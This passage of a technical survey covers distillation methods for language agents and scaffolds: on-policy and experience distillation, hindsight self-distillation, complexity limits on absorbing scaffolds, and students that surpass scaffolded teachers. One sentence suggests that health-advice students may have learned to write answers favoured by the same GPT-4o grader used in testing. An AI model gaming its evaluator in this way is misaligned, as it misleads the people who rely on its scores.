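On-policy distillation replaces DAgger's recommended action with a full set of probabilities. The student writes text, and the teacher reads the same text and gives a probability for every token that could have come next. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, traces the method to two papers from 2024. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) gives the usual loss, which is equivalent to

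L = E[ Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | sₜ) log ( p(v | sₜ) / q(v | sₜ) ) ]

where p is the student, q is the teacher, sₜ is the task plus everything the student has written so far, and v runs over the possible next tokens. The average is over the student's own outputs. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the forward version, in which p and q change places.

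Suppose the agent on the calendar bug has just seen a test fail, and its next token can be "read", "edit" or "submit".

| | read | edit | submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Teacher, q | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| log(q/p) | +0.18 | +0.24 | −2.30 |
| Student after one update | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The reverse KL is 0.30, and nearly all the disagreement comes from "submit". The last row shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind the student's probabilities. Many implementations save computation by computing log(q/p) only for the token the student wrote, which gives the same result on average.

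If the student writes "submit", the teacher next reads a history that ends in a premature submission and gives probabilities for what should follow. About 20 such histories would appear in a hundred of the student's runs, compared with about two in a hundred of the teacher's. The method therefore supplies the examples that imitation lacks.

The weakness of reverse KL is that it changes each token's score in proportion to the probability the student already gives that token. Suppose a text game has one right command and one wrong one, and the right command has probability 0.001 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher. Forward KL then raises the right command's score about 100 times as hard as reverse KL. If training scores only the sampled tokens, the right command is scored about once in a thousand tries.

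*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) shows a similar limit in synthetic tasks. The accuracy of the student's outputs rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models tested when the teacher had a skill that the student lacked, but it never exceeded about 30% when the teacher had facts that the student lacked. The teacher gave high probability to the right digits, while the student spread its probability over candidates it couldn't tell apart.

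Scoring token by token can also leave a student stuck on a wrong path. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, note that it gives the student partial corrections but never a complete one. They instead supervise whole steps, as a compromise between fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, and this did better than both on reasoning and agent tasks.

On-policy distillation takes more compute than imitation because the student must keep generating new text and the teacher must process it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes that imitation can reuse existing data. A version of on-policy distillation that needs less compute uses a fixed set of outputs generated by the student before distillation begins, and *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that this often works better than generating new ones. In nearly all the model pairs it tracks,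 new outputs grew longer during training. In pairs that do not use long reasoning, they also tended to drift towards text on which the teacher was less certain.

### Context distillation and Experience Distillation

Many scaffolds cannot act as the teacher in on-policy distillation. A program that samples 64 answers and takes a vote has no next-token probabilities to compare with the student's. A scaffold that only adds text to the prompt does have them, because its output still comes from a single model. Context distillation exploits this. If x is the task and c the added text, the student minimises

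KL( p₀(· | x, c) ‖ p(· | x) )

where p₀ is the base model and p starts as a copy of it. The student learns to act as though it had read c.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to what an agent learns by trial and error, and calls the problem Experience Distillation. The agent attempts a task several times with its earlier attempts in the prompt, which typically adds more than 80,000 tokens. The teacher is the original model, given a condensed version of this record. At each point in the record, the teacher writes the decision it would now make. These decisions are not executed, so distillation needs no further contact with the environment. The student then trains to make the same decisions without the record.

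| | 749 software tasks | Six text games | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.3% | 18.5 | 0% |
| Base model with the record in its prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned directly on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 | 3.8% and −2.6% |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 | 64.8% and 93.4% |

The paper's main claim of at least 64.8% therefore holds in both domains. The 3.8% it reports for direct fine-tuning is the software result. In the games, direct fine-tuning made the agent slightly worse, probably because a record of trial and error is mostly exploration, and direct fine-tuning teaches the student to repeat it.

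These tests used the tasks that the agent had practised on, so much of the gain may be specific to them. On 494 new software tasks, the student solved 8.8% with one attempt at each, compared with 4.6% for the base model. Gou and colleagues also repeated the procedure five times on six games, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. They used the same games throughout, so the result shows that gains can accumulate, but not that each cycle made the next more productive.

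Experience Distillation needs fewer attempts than standard reinforcement learning, but the teacher has to generate a lot of text. On the software tasks, a standard reinforcement learning method reached only 17.7% with 9.6 times as many attempts. For the student to keep 64.8% of the gain, the teacher had to generate 2.79 times as many tokens as the 61.7 million in the original records. When the teacher generated only 0.17 times as many, the student kept 31.8%.

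Gou and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation with the same teacher on two of the games. It kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% for their usual method. They suggest that without the record, the student rarely made the good decisions, so the teacher had little chance to reinforce them. The compounding-error argument would predict the opposite result, because on-policy distillation trains the student on the situations it reaches itself.

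Context that must change with the situation may also distil poorly. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) studied an agent acting in a physical setting, with a teacher that looked up lessons from past episodes. An exploratory analysis suggested that the student had learned the teacher's average correction but not how to adjust it to each case.

### Scoring actions in hindsight

A model with extra context can also score what it did without that context. The student acts normally, and the same model then reads the finished actions again with a skill description, feedback or a solution added to the prompt. For each token the student wrote, the difference

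Δ = log p(token | history and extra context) − log p(token | history)

is positive if the added text makes the token more likely. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. It gives an agent feedback on every token, whereas GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train DeepSeek-R1, gives a whole run one reward.

*Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation alone broke down in long interactions. One model's accuracy at answering questions by searching fell from 31.7% to zero. The gap between the two sets of scores widened from turn to turn, and more than half of all tokens had a negative Δ. A negative Δ may indicate a mistake, but it may also mean that the retrieved skill was irrelevant or that the model misapplied it.

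SDAR therefore keeps GRPO as the main objective and adds a small term that raises the probability of each token with weight 1/(1 + e^(−5Δ)), where Δ is the log of the token's probability with the skill divided by its probability without it. If a skill doubles a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight is 0.97. If the skill halves it to 0.1, the weight is 0.03, about 32 times smaller. Only the GRPO term can lower a token's probability.

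SDAR draws its skills from a fixed library, whereas in *SEED* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) the model writes its own. After each run, the model analyses what happened, describes a reusable strategy or a mistake to avoid, and rescores its actions with that description in the prompt. As the model improves, its analyses can improve too. To teach it the format, the team first fine-tuned it on analyses that GLM-5.2, an outside model, had written of 1,440 runs.

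Both papers tested two Qwen2.5 models and a smaller Qwen3 model on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and search-based questions. The trained models in the table had no access to skills during the test.

| | GRPO | SDAR | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 46.1% | 53.9% | 92.0% |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 75.0% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 81.2% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
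| WebShop, 1.7B | 38.3% | 58.6% | 77.3% |
| WebShop, 3B | 63.3% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| WebShop, 7B | 72.6% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
| Search questions, 1.7B | 40.8% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Search questions, 3B | 36.4% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| Search questions, 7B | 42.0% | 49.0% | 48.6% |

For the 3B model, about four-fifths of SDAR's seven-point gain over GRPO on search questions comes from Bamboogle, one of the seven question sets. After GRPO training, the model scored 26.4% on Bamboogle, far below the 59.7% it scored before any training.

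SEED's gains on ALFWorld are larger, but part of them may come from GLM-5.2. Without the initial fine-tuning on GLM-5.2's analyses, the 3B model scored 86.0% instead of 91.8%. That is still 11 points above GRPO, and this margin is the better estimate of what the model gained from its own hindsight. With the fine-tuning but without the continuing self-distillation, it scored 87.0%, so the gains from the two largely overlap. SEED also adds the work of writing an analysis of every run.

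A search agent that has seen the evidence stops searching early, so Wu and colleagues, in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, use hindsight only to adjust the size of updates from failed runs. They typically multiply GRPO's penalty for each step by the step's probability without the evidence divided by its probability with it, up to a cap. If the evidence doubles a step's probability, the penalty halves.

GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score over three benchmarks of web research and factual questions from 41.2 to 43.6, and the step-level method raised it to 46.0. Its training steps took only about 5% longer, but DeepSeek-V3.2 first had to collect evidence for about 6,000 questions. On part of the BrowseComp benchmark, copying the informed model directly scored 11.8%, below GRPO's 12.8%, and shortened the average run from 36.1 turns to 30.9. Adjusting penalties token by token also scored 11.8%, while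 adjusting them by whole steps scored 14.5%.

### An independent comparison

Each of these gains was reported by the team that proposed the method. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four benchmarks and three sizes of Qwen3.5. The ten did not include SEED or the step-level method for search agents. GRPO averaged 49.7, and only two of the ten did better, at 54.3 and 51.3. SDAR averaged 46.3 and beat GRPO in three of the 12 combinations of model size and benchmark.

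Several methods collapsed during training. One reached 60.0% on ALFWorld early on, then scored 4.3% or lower on six consecutive checks before finishing at 79.3%. Another, the plain combination of GRPO and self-distillation without SDAR's weighting, fell from 39.3% to zero and ended at 2.1%. Zhong and colleagues show that the hindsight scores have no effect on the gradient in that version, so the added term just trains the model to repeat whatever it did, including its failures.

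Self-distillation also took longer than GRPO in 112 of 120 comparisons, and in 58 of those it scored lower. SDAR lengthened training on ALFWorld by 5% to 18%. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because Zhong and colleagues trained each one only once per setting, and some may do better with other settings or models. But the comparison weakens the case that hindsight scores reliably improve on reinforcement learning alone.

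## How much of a scaffold a model of the same size can absorb

A better way of copying the teacher helps only if the student can do what the teacher does. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this with students the same size as the base model. Those students stayed below their teachers, much as AlphaGo Zero's network stayed below the same network with search. Gai and colleagues attribute this gap to a limit on what a network of fixed size can compute. They prove that such a limit exists for students that reason only briefly, but it is less certain that the limit explains their experiments.

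### Brackets and Sokoban

The first task was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, with every bracket closed in the right order. The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a 5×5 grid with up to three walls. Gai and colleagues trained base models of 680,000 parameters on correct examples, then tested the models on similar problems and on shifted ones, in which the four kinds of bracket had different frequencies or the puzzles tended to need more moves.

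One scaffold, called VGB, lets the model take a step and then decides whether to undo it. Let V(s) be the chance that the base model finishes correctly from position s, and V(s,a) the chance after step a. The scaffold undoes the step with probability

max(ε, 1 − V(s,a) / V(s))

where ε is a minimum. If a Sokoban move cuts the chance of success from 60% to 15%, the scaffold undoes it three times in four.

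The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, was A* search. It keeps a queue of board positions and continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and distance from the box to the target. It then adds the positions reached by the base model's two most likely moves. This teacher solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of shifted ones.

Each student learned to write out the scaffold's log, including the steps the scaffold undid, and then worked without a scaffold or verifier. Students trained from scratch did worse than the base model, while those fine-tuned from the base model performed close to its level, well below the teacher's.

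To see whether the training setup was at fault, Gai and colleagues varied the format of the logs, the number of logs (1,000 to 20,000), the number of training steps (3,000 to 8,000), the share of ordinary examples in the mix (0 to 100%) and the share of shifted puzzles. None of these changes brought a student up to its teacher's level. With VGB, raising the share of ordinary examples from 0 to 30% repaired the damage done by training on logs alone, and raising it further made almost no difference.

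Noise in the training logs may also explain part of VGB's gap. One version of its verifier estimates V by letting the base model complete the solution and counting the successes. It used 1,000 completions per estimate in evaluation but only one when generating the training logs, so the student learned from a noisier scaffold than the one it was measured against. The A* scaffold uses no such estimates, and its students also fell short.

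### A tree of calls on competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues next used Qwen3-1.7B, a pre-trained model, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. Their scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. Each leaf solves the problem independently, and every other node reads its children's solutions and writes a new one. A tree with four children per node and three levels of merging takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

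The team turned each run that ended in a correct answer into one long text and trained the students to write it in one go. The base model solved about 31% of 500 test problems. The teacher, an 85-call scaffold, solved 43.6%. The students levelled off near 36%, so they kept about five points of the scaffold's nearly 13-point gain over the base model.

With small trees, the student recovered most of the teacher's gain. As the trees grew, the teacher kept improving but the student did not, and it collapsed when trees had three levels of merging.

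The students had been trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. Enlarging that set gained 2.2 points, and training every weight made little difference. A student with four billion parameters outperformed the teacher. However, Gai and colleagues ran their training comparisons on a four-call tree, so this student probably did not have to match the 85-call teacher. The larger model may also have been better at mathematics before it was trained on the scaffold's outputs.

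### Why finding a path is harder than checking a link

The proposed explanation is that combining many easy steps can be much harder than doing any one of them. The example in the proof is path-finding, which means deciding from a table of one-way links between N points whether a route leads from one given point to another. Checking a single link takes one look-up.

Suppose there are six points with links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, D→E and F→E. A scaffold can use breadth-first search to find every point reachable from A. It keeps a list of the points it has visited and a list of those it has just reached, called the frontier. In each round it queries the model about every possible link from a frontier point to an unvisited one.

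| Round | Frontier | Unvisited | Links checked | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | D, E, F | 6 | D |
| 3 | D | E, F | 2 | E |
| 4 | E | F | 1 | none |

The search stops after 14 look-ups, having found a route to E but none to F. For N points, it takes at most N² look-ups and uses memory proportional to N. The model only looks up links, and ordinary code does the rest.

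A student without the scaffold has to answer directly from the table. To show what it cannot do, theorists compare it with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines two relevant classes of problem. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth. This means that the longest chain of gates stays the same length however long the input gets. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input's length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which test whether more than half of their inputs are 1.

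Checking one link is in AC⁰. A transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models, has a fixed number of layers, and a few levels of gates can simulate each one, with majority gates handling the averaging. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, whatever a transformer computes in one pass is therefore in TC⁰.

Path-finding belongs to NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve if it is allowed to guess and its memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a machine can guess a route one point at a time, storing only its current point and the number of steps taken. Path-finding is also as hard as any problem in NL, because an AC⁰ circuit can translate any other NL problem into it. So if TC⁰ circuits could find paths in every graph, TC⁰ would contain all of NL.

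Most theorists believe it does not, but nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

A chain of thought (reasoning the model writes before its answer) does not help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. For an input of 1,023 bits, for example, a chain of ten tokens from a two-symbol alphabet has only 1,024 possible versions. Checking them all in parallel adds only two levels of gates, so the student stays in TC⁰. Unless TC⁰ contains NL, no such student can find paths correctly in every graph, although the scaffold can do so with a model that only looks up links.

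### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns graphs of unlimited size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can find paths in all graphs up to a certain size. The construction first marks pairs of points joined by one link, then those within two links, then four, and so on, using two layers for each doubling. In the example above, two doublings are enough to find the three-link route from A to E.

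With this method, a 32-layer model can handle 128 points and an 80-layer model about 2.1 billion. For N points, the model also needs N³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points, and training might never produce the right weights. But the brackets and Sokoban puzzles also had a fixed size, so the theorem does not by itself rule out a student that solves them.

The theorem also does not cover long reasoning. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that an idealised transformer can solve every problem in P, including path-finding, if its chain of thought may grow polynomially with the input. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove for three variants of the transformer that the chain need not be much longer than the algorithm it carries out. Textbook methods for sorting or finding shortest routes take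 only modestly more tokens than steps, and the overhead grows as a power of the logarithm. Older constructions could require as many tokens as the square of the number of steps.

This weakens the link between the proof and the experiments. The theorem covers brief reasoning, but the Sokoban students wrote out a log that grew with the search, and the mathematics students wrote out a whole tree of solutions. They may have failed because long logs are hard to learn, because mistakes accumulated, or because the logs left out some of the work. A VGB log, for instance, contains at most the verifier's score and never the completions behind it, so the student has to guess in one pass what the scaffold measured.

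Some scaffolds also add less than a search does. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones, where the task is to decide which of two points is connected to a third. Under a conjecture similar to the one above, a single chain of polynomial length can always solve the task, while a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing.

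Mirtaheri and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up one point's neighbours. On two separate paths of 20 links each, 19 look-ups are always enough to answer the question, but with nine or fewer the solver has only a 50% chance of being right. Voting over short chains stays within TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule out a student absorbing a scaffold that only votes over short answers. The obstacle applies to scaffolds that carry results from one call to the next.

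### Larger students, simpler scaffolds and longer reasoning

To test what narrows the gap, Gai and colleagues also trained students of 12 sizes, from 100,000 to several million parameters, on the same logs. With VGB on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the teacher on both ordinary and shifted puzzles. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student matched the teacher.

The evidence that simpler scaffolds are easier to absorb is weaker. On the bracket task, Gai and colleagues replaced VGB with a rule that deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier flags a mistake. The students came close to the teacher on ordinary strings, but the base model already got 94.7% of those right. On shifted strings, the scaffold with a perfect verifier raised the score from 65.0% to 87.3%, while the best student trained on the scaffold's logs reached 68.0%, a gain of 3 points compared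 with the scaffold's 22. The small trees in the mathematics experiment are better evidence.

For longer reasoning, Gai and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. To solve (3 + 4) × 5 − 2, a model can write 7 × 5 − 2, then 2 − 2, then 0. The test problems had 20 such steps. They trained models to write only the first L steps before giving the answer, then ran each model alone and inside a scaffold that sampled 16 candidates for every step and kept a correct one.

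With the scaffold, accuracy was high for every L. Without it, models trained on few steps did far worse. Accuracy was still well below the scaffold's when only two of the 20 steps were left out (L = 18), then jumped to match it at L = 19. The scaffold's verifier knew the correct steps. The experiment shows that longer reasoning can replace a scaffold, but it involved no distillation, so it doesn't show that a student learns such reasoning from one.

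With a simple enough scaffold, a student of the same size can match or beat its teacher. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-8B on a scaffold with two calls. To classify a legal case, the first call reads similar cases and proposes a criminal charge, and the second checks the charge against cases that support it and cases that don't. The trained student scored 69.5 on this task without the scaffold, while the original model scored 60.2 with the scaffold. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same labelled cases reached 62.4, so some of the improvement came from the labels.

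The student absorbed the scaffold's way of arguing rather than its collection of cases. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a sample of the student's reasoning from late in training, and 97.5% of the answers cited a specific past case, although the prompt contained none. They also point out that a model cannot absorb live access to tools, because its weights do not contain information that only a new query would return.

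### Training models to write out a search

Researchers were teaching models to search in text before long reasoning became common. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 41, one solution is 5 × 7 + 2 × 3. They wrote out the complete searches of 12 simple programs as text, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, and trained a 250-million-parameter model on this text.

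That model solved 51.3% of new problems. An identical model trained only on the best solutions solved 25.7%, even though all 500,000 of its examples were correct and only about 57% of the searches used to train the first model had succeeded. Training on searches that recovered from dead ends helped more than training on additional correct answers. The search-trained model was slightly less accurate than the average of the programs that generated its training searches, but it also had to do the arithmetic itself. Further training with STaR or reinforcement learning let it solve some problems that none of the programs could.

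The main practical limit was the length of the searches. A search with five numbers instead of four could take 60,000 tokens, but the model could read only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that the method therefore relied on shorter searches that found fewer solutions.

Modern scaffolds run into the same limit. Gai and colleagues tried their tree on QED-Nano, a four-billion-parameter model trained to write Olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls brought no clear gain. A tree of 40 calls brought one, but the full record of a run was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once. The team did not train a student on it. Training on the final proofs alone would avoid this limit, but the student would have to produce in one attempt what took the scaffold 40 calls.

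Newer work tries other formats. *TSLM* (2026) describes a model that writes an explicit tree of alternatives instead of a single stream and can solve larger grids than those it trained on. Reasoning models also search in ordinary text. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs models' searches from their reasoning during a game. GPT-OSS-120B explored larger trees and won more often when set to reason for longer, with no change to its weights.

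### Absorbing the reasoning itself

A model that writes out its search still uses compute for every token. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training removes those tokens too. In one task, the model keeps a running total modulo n. With n = 7, a starting value of 3 and inputs of 5, 6 and 2, the totals are 1, 0 and 2. They first trained small transformers to write every total, then deleted the totals from the training examples one at a time until only the last remained. Deng and colleagues had introduced this kind of curriculum in 2024 and used it to teach models to multiply in a single step.

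Models trained only on the final totals failed, while models that wrote every total succeeded, even on shifted inputs, whose sums were unusually distributed. Models that had absorbed the steps often scored above 95% on ordinary inputs but were much less likely to do so on shifted ones. In runs with n = 3 and n = 4, accuracy on shifted inputs fell as more totals were removed. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts that work for typical inputs. A developer who tested such a model only on familiar problems would miss the drop in accuracy.

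For a given number of parameters, wide networks absorbed the steps more reliably than deep ones, and even a single layer could sometimes do it, so the absorbed steps do not need a layer each. Merrill and Sabharwal found that depth helped more than width on a harder task, tracking a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. About five extra layers doubled the length of sequence a model could handle, while doubling the width added only about seven items. The results probably differ because a running total depends only on the sum of the inputs, which a shallow network can compute in parallel, whereas the order of the rearrangements matters.

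Prime values of n were harder to absorb, with 11 and 13 causing more failures than 14, 15 or 16. A network can count modulo 12 with fewer units by counting modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately, but 11 is prime and can't be split this way.

A student can also fail to learn something it is large enough to compute. One example is parity, the task of saying whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. This is computationally hard to learn from inputs and answers alone. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn it in polynomial time if training first shows it the intermediate parities and then removes them one by one. The final network computes parity correctly on every input without intermediate steps. They attribute the contrast with the running totals mainly to a simplification in the proof, which fixes the arithmetic part of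 the network in advance. The models in the experiments had to relearn that part as the steps were removed.

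## When the trained model beats its scaffolded teacher

Some students have overtaken the systems that taught them. The simplest reason is that developers throw away the teacher's failures before training. But the same-size students that Gai and colleagues trained on competition mathematics levelled off near 36%, below their teacher's 43.6%.

### How a student can overtake its teacher

Suppose a scaffolded teacher attempts each of 100 tasks four times and succeeds half the time. A verifier rejects the 200 failed runs, and the student trains on the 200 successful ones. If the student learned to reproduce them perfectly, it would succeed every time, while its teacher would still fail half the time.

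How close the student gets to this depends on why the teacher fails. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the student trains on at least one successful run for about 94 of the 100 tasks. But if the teacher always solves 50 of the tasks and never solves the other 50, all the successful runs come from the first 50 and filtering gives the student no advantage. Filtering also doesn't help when runs fail through bad luck, such as a website crashing during half of them, because the teacher behaved the same way in the runs that failed.

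Whether the student beats the teacher can also depend on whether the teacher may use the verifier during the test. On tasks where each attempt has a 50% chance of success, a teacher with the verifier could try up to four times, stop at the first success and solve 94% of the tasks. A student that solves 80% in one attempt does better than the teacher's average run, but worse than the teacher with its verifier.

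*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) applies this kind of filtering to robot control. The student imitates only those teacher runs that a simulator marked as successful, then trains further with reinforcement learning.

Training can also average out random mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 55% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote over three answers is wrong 43% of the time, and a vote over 65 answers is still wrong 21% of the time. A student that trains on many such votes, across many similar questions, can learn the answer that wins most often.

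Training on majority-vote answers only works if the model's most common answer is right. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the error caused by drawing too few answers from a bias in the model's most common answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer 55% of the time, a larger vote chooses that answer more often. They note that identifying this bias generally requires outside supervision.

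A third advantage is that the student learns from all the tasks together. Most scaffolds start each task from scratch, so an agent that works out a booking system's date format on one task has to work it out again on the next. A student needs to learn it only once. In *OneSearch-V2* (2026), a search model that worked without keyword hints outperformed a separately trained model that received them. Learning from many searches together could explain this, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

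Finally, reinforcement learning rewards success rather than resemblance to the teacher, so a student can keep improving after it has learned to imitate. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six tests, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. Students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation stayed below the teacher. The teacher was a different model from the student. It uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token, so the student did not clearly need less compute to run.

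### GRADUS: a student of a stronger model

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined filtering with reinforcement learning in a method called GRADUS, which trains agents to follow the rules of a particular tool environment. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel an uninsured economy booking because their plans changed. The rules forbid this but allow customers to cancel any business-class booking, so the agent has to upgrade the booking first.

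A strong model, the proposer, writes each task and a reference solution. It then attempts the task several times in parallel without seeing the reference, and an evaluator's feedback guides its retries. A program replays both solutions from the same starting state and accepts them if they lead to the same outcome and the attempt passes the policy checks. If the outcomes differ, the proposer repairs the task or searches for a better solution instead of discarding it. This counteracts the bias towards easy tasks: medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted at first and 83% of those recovered in the third round.

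The table shows results for two proposers with the same student, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first column covers the hallucination tasks in CAR-Bench, a test for in-car voice assistants, and the second covers airline customer service in τ²-Bench.

| | CAR-Bench hallucination, Claude Opus 4.5 as proposer | Airline, Qwen3-235B as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer, one attempt | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Proposer, solved within four attempts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
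| Proposer, with feedback and retries | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Student before training | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Student after imitation | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Student after reinforcement learning | 0.91 | not reported |

After imitation, both students did better than a single attempt by their proposer but worse than the proposer with retries. Only reinforcement learning brought the CAR-Bench student past 0.88. The student's lead of 0.03 is small, since its score had a standard deviation of 0.02 over five runs.

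The hallucination tasks were also unusually favourable to the student. Over all six groups of tasks in the two benchmarks, the student averaged 0.86 in one attempt and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.81. Without the hallucination tasks, the averages are almost equal, at 0.848 and 0.844. Matching a much stronger model is still a large gain for the student, but it isn't self-improvement, because Opus 4.5 wrote the tasks and demonstrated the solutions.

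Filtering does not explain the whole gain. With Qwen3-235B as proposer, a student trained on unverified first attempts scored 0.65 on telecom customer service, where the proposer scored 0.50. Checking and repairing the attempts raised the student's score to 0.75. The student trained without filtering may have benefited from averaging or from pooling lessons across tasks. Or the proposer's own tasks may have been easier for it than the benchmark's, so that fewer of its first attempts failed.

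### AgentArk: a student of a debate

In Luo, Jin and colleagues' *AgentArk* (2026), the teacher is a debate among five copies of a model. The copies answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers for up to three rounds, and then another copy summarises the result. Unlike multi-agent self-supervision, AgentArk filters the training data with an answer key. The team favoured reasoning in which an agent made a mistake, accepted criticism and reached the right answer.

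Distillation improved the models by 4.8% on average, but they still performed slightly worse than the debate. Most of them were smaller than Qwen3-32B, the model that debated. Increasing the number of debaters from five to 20 modestly improved an eight-billion-parameter student but did not improve a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

In the most relevant test for self-improvement, Qwen3-8B learned from debates among copies of itself. With the best of three training methods, its score on GSM8K rose from 88.17% to 88.42%, or about three more of the 1,319 test problems. That method trains a separate model to score reasoning steps and uses the scores as rewards. Directly imitating the debates' reasoning lowered the score to 87.11%. Qwen3-8B also improved by only 0.16 points on medical exam questions, from 59.65% to 59.81%, so the small gain on GSM8K wasn't just because the benchmark is nearly solved.

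### Students of their own combined answers

Two studies from 2025 found larger gains when a model learned from a combination of its own answers. Both gave the scaffold the student's latest answers throughout training, so the teacher can improve along with the student.

In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a model answered each question eight times, and a frozen copy of the original model combined the eight answers into one. For mathematics, the model being trained earned a reward when its final answer matched the combined one. For health advice, which has no single right answer, the frozen copy turned the combined response into a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the advice recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o then checked each of the trained model's answers against the list.

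| | Base model | Scaffold | Student, imitation only | Student, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Health, Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Health, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | not tested | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 | not tested | 0.83 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.52 | not tested | 0.56 |

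The students that only imitated the combined health answers scored below the scaffold, while those trained with reinforcement learning scored above it. The result is least certain for Qwen, because another comparison in the same paper gave its scaffold 0.44 on health and 0.86 on mathematics, which would put the student slightly behind on both. The health students may also have learned to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly, since GPT-4o graded the final test too, although it used criteria written by physicians.

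*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler scaffold. The model answers a question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and answers that match it earn a reward. The model trains directly on the test questions but never sees the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. In a separate comparison, the trained model's average accuracy with a single answer was higher on every benchmark than the base model's accuracy with a 64-answer vote.

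At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 7 twice, 12 once and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote wrongly makes 7 the label, but the seven other wrong answers correctly earn nothing. Zuo and colleagues give this as the reason training works despite bad labels. The explanation is incomplete, because on this question training makes only the wrong answer 7 more likely. The improvement presumably comes from questions with correct labels, including what the model learns from them that helps on the others.

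Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct.

### Whether the scaffold still helps

None of these comparisons gives the student and the teacher equal computation at test time.

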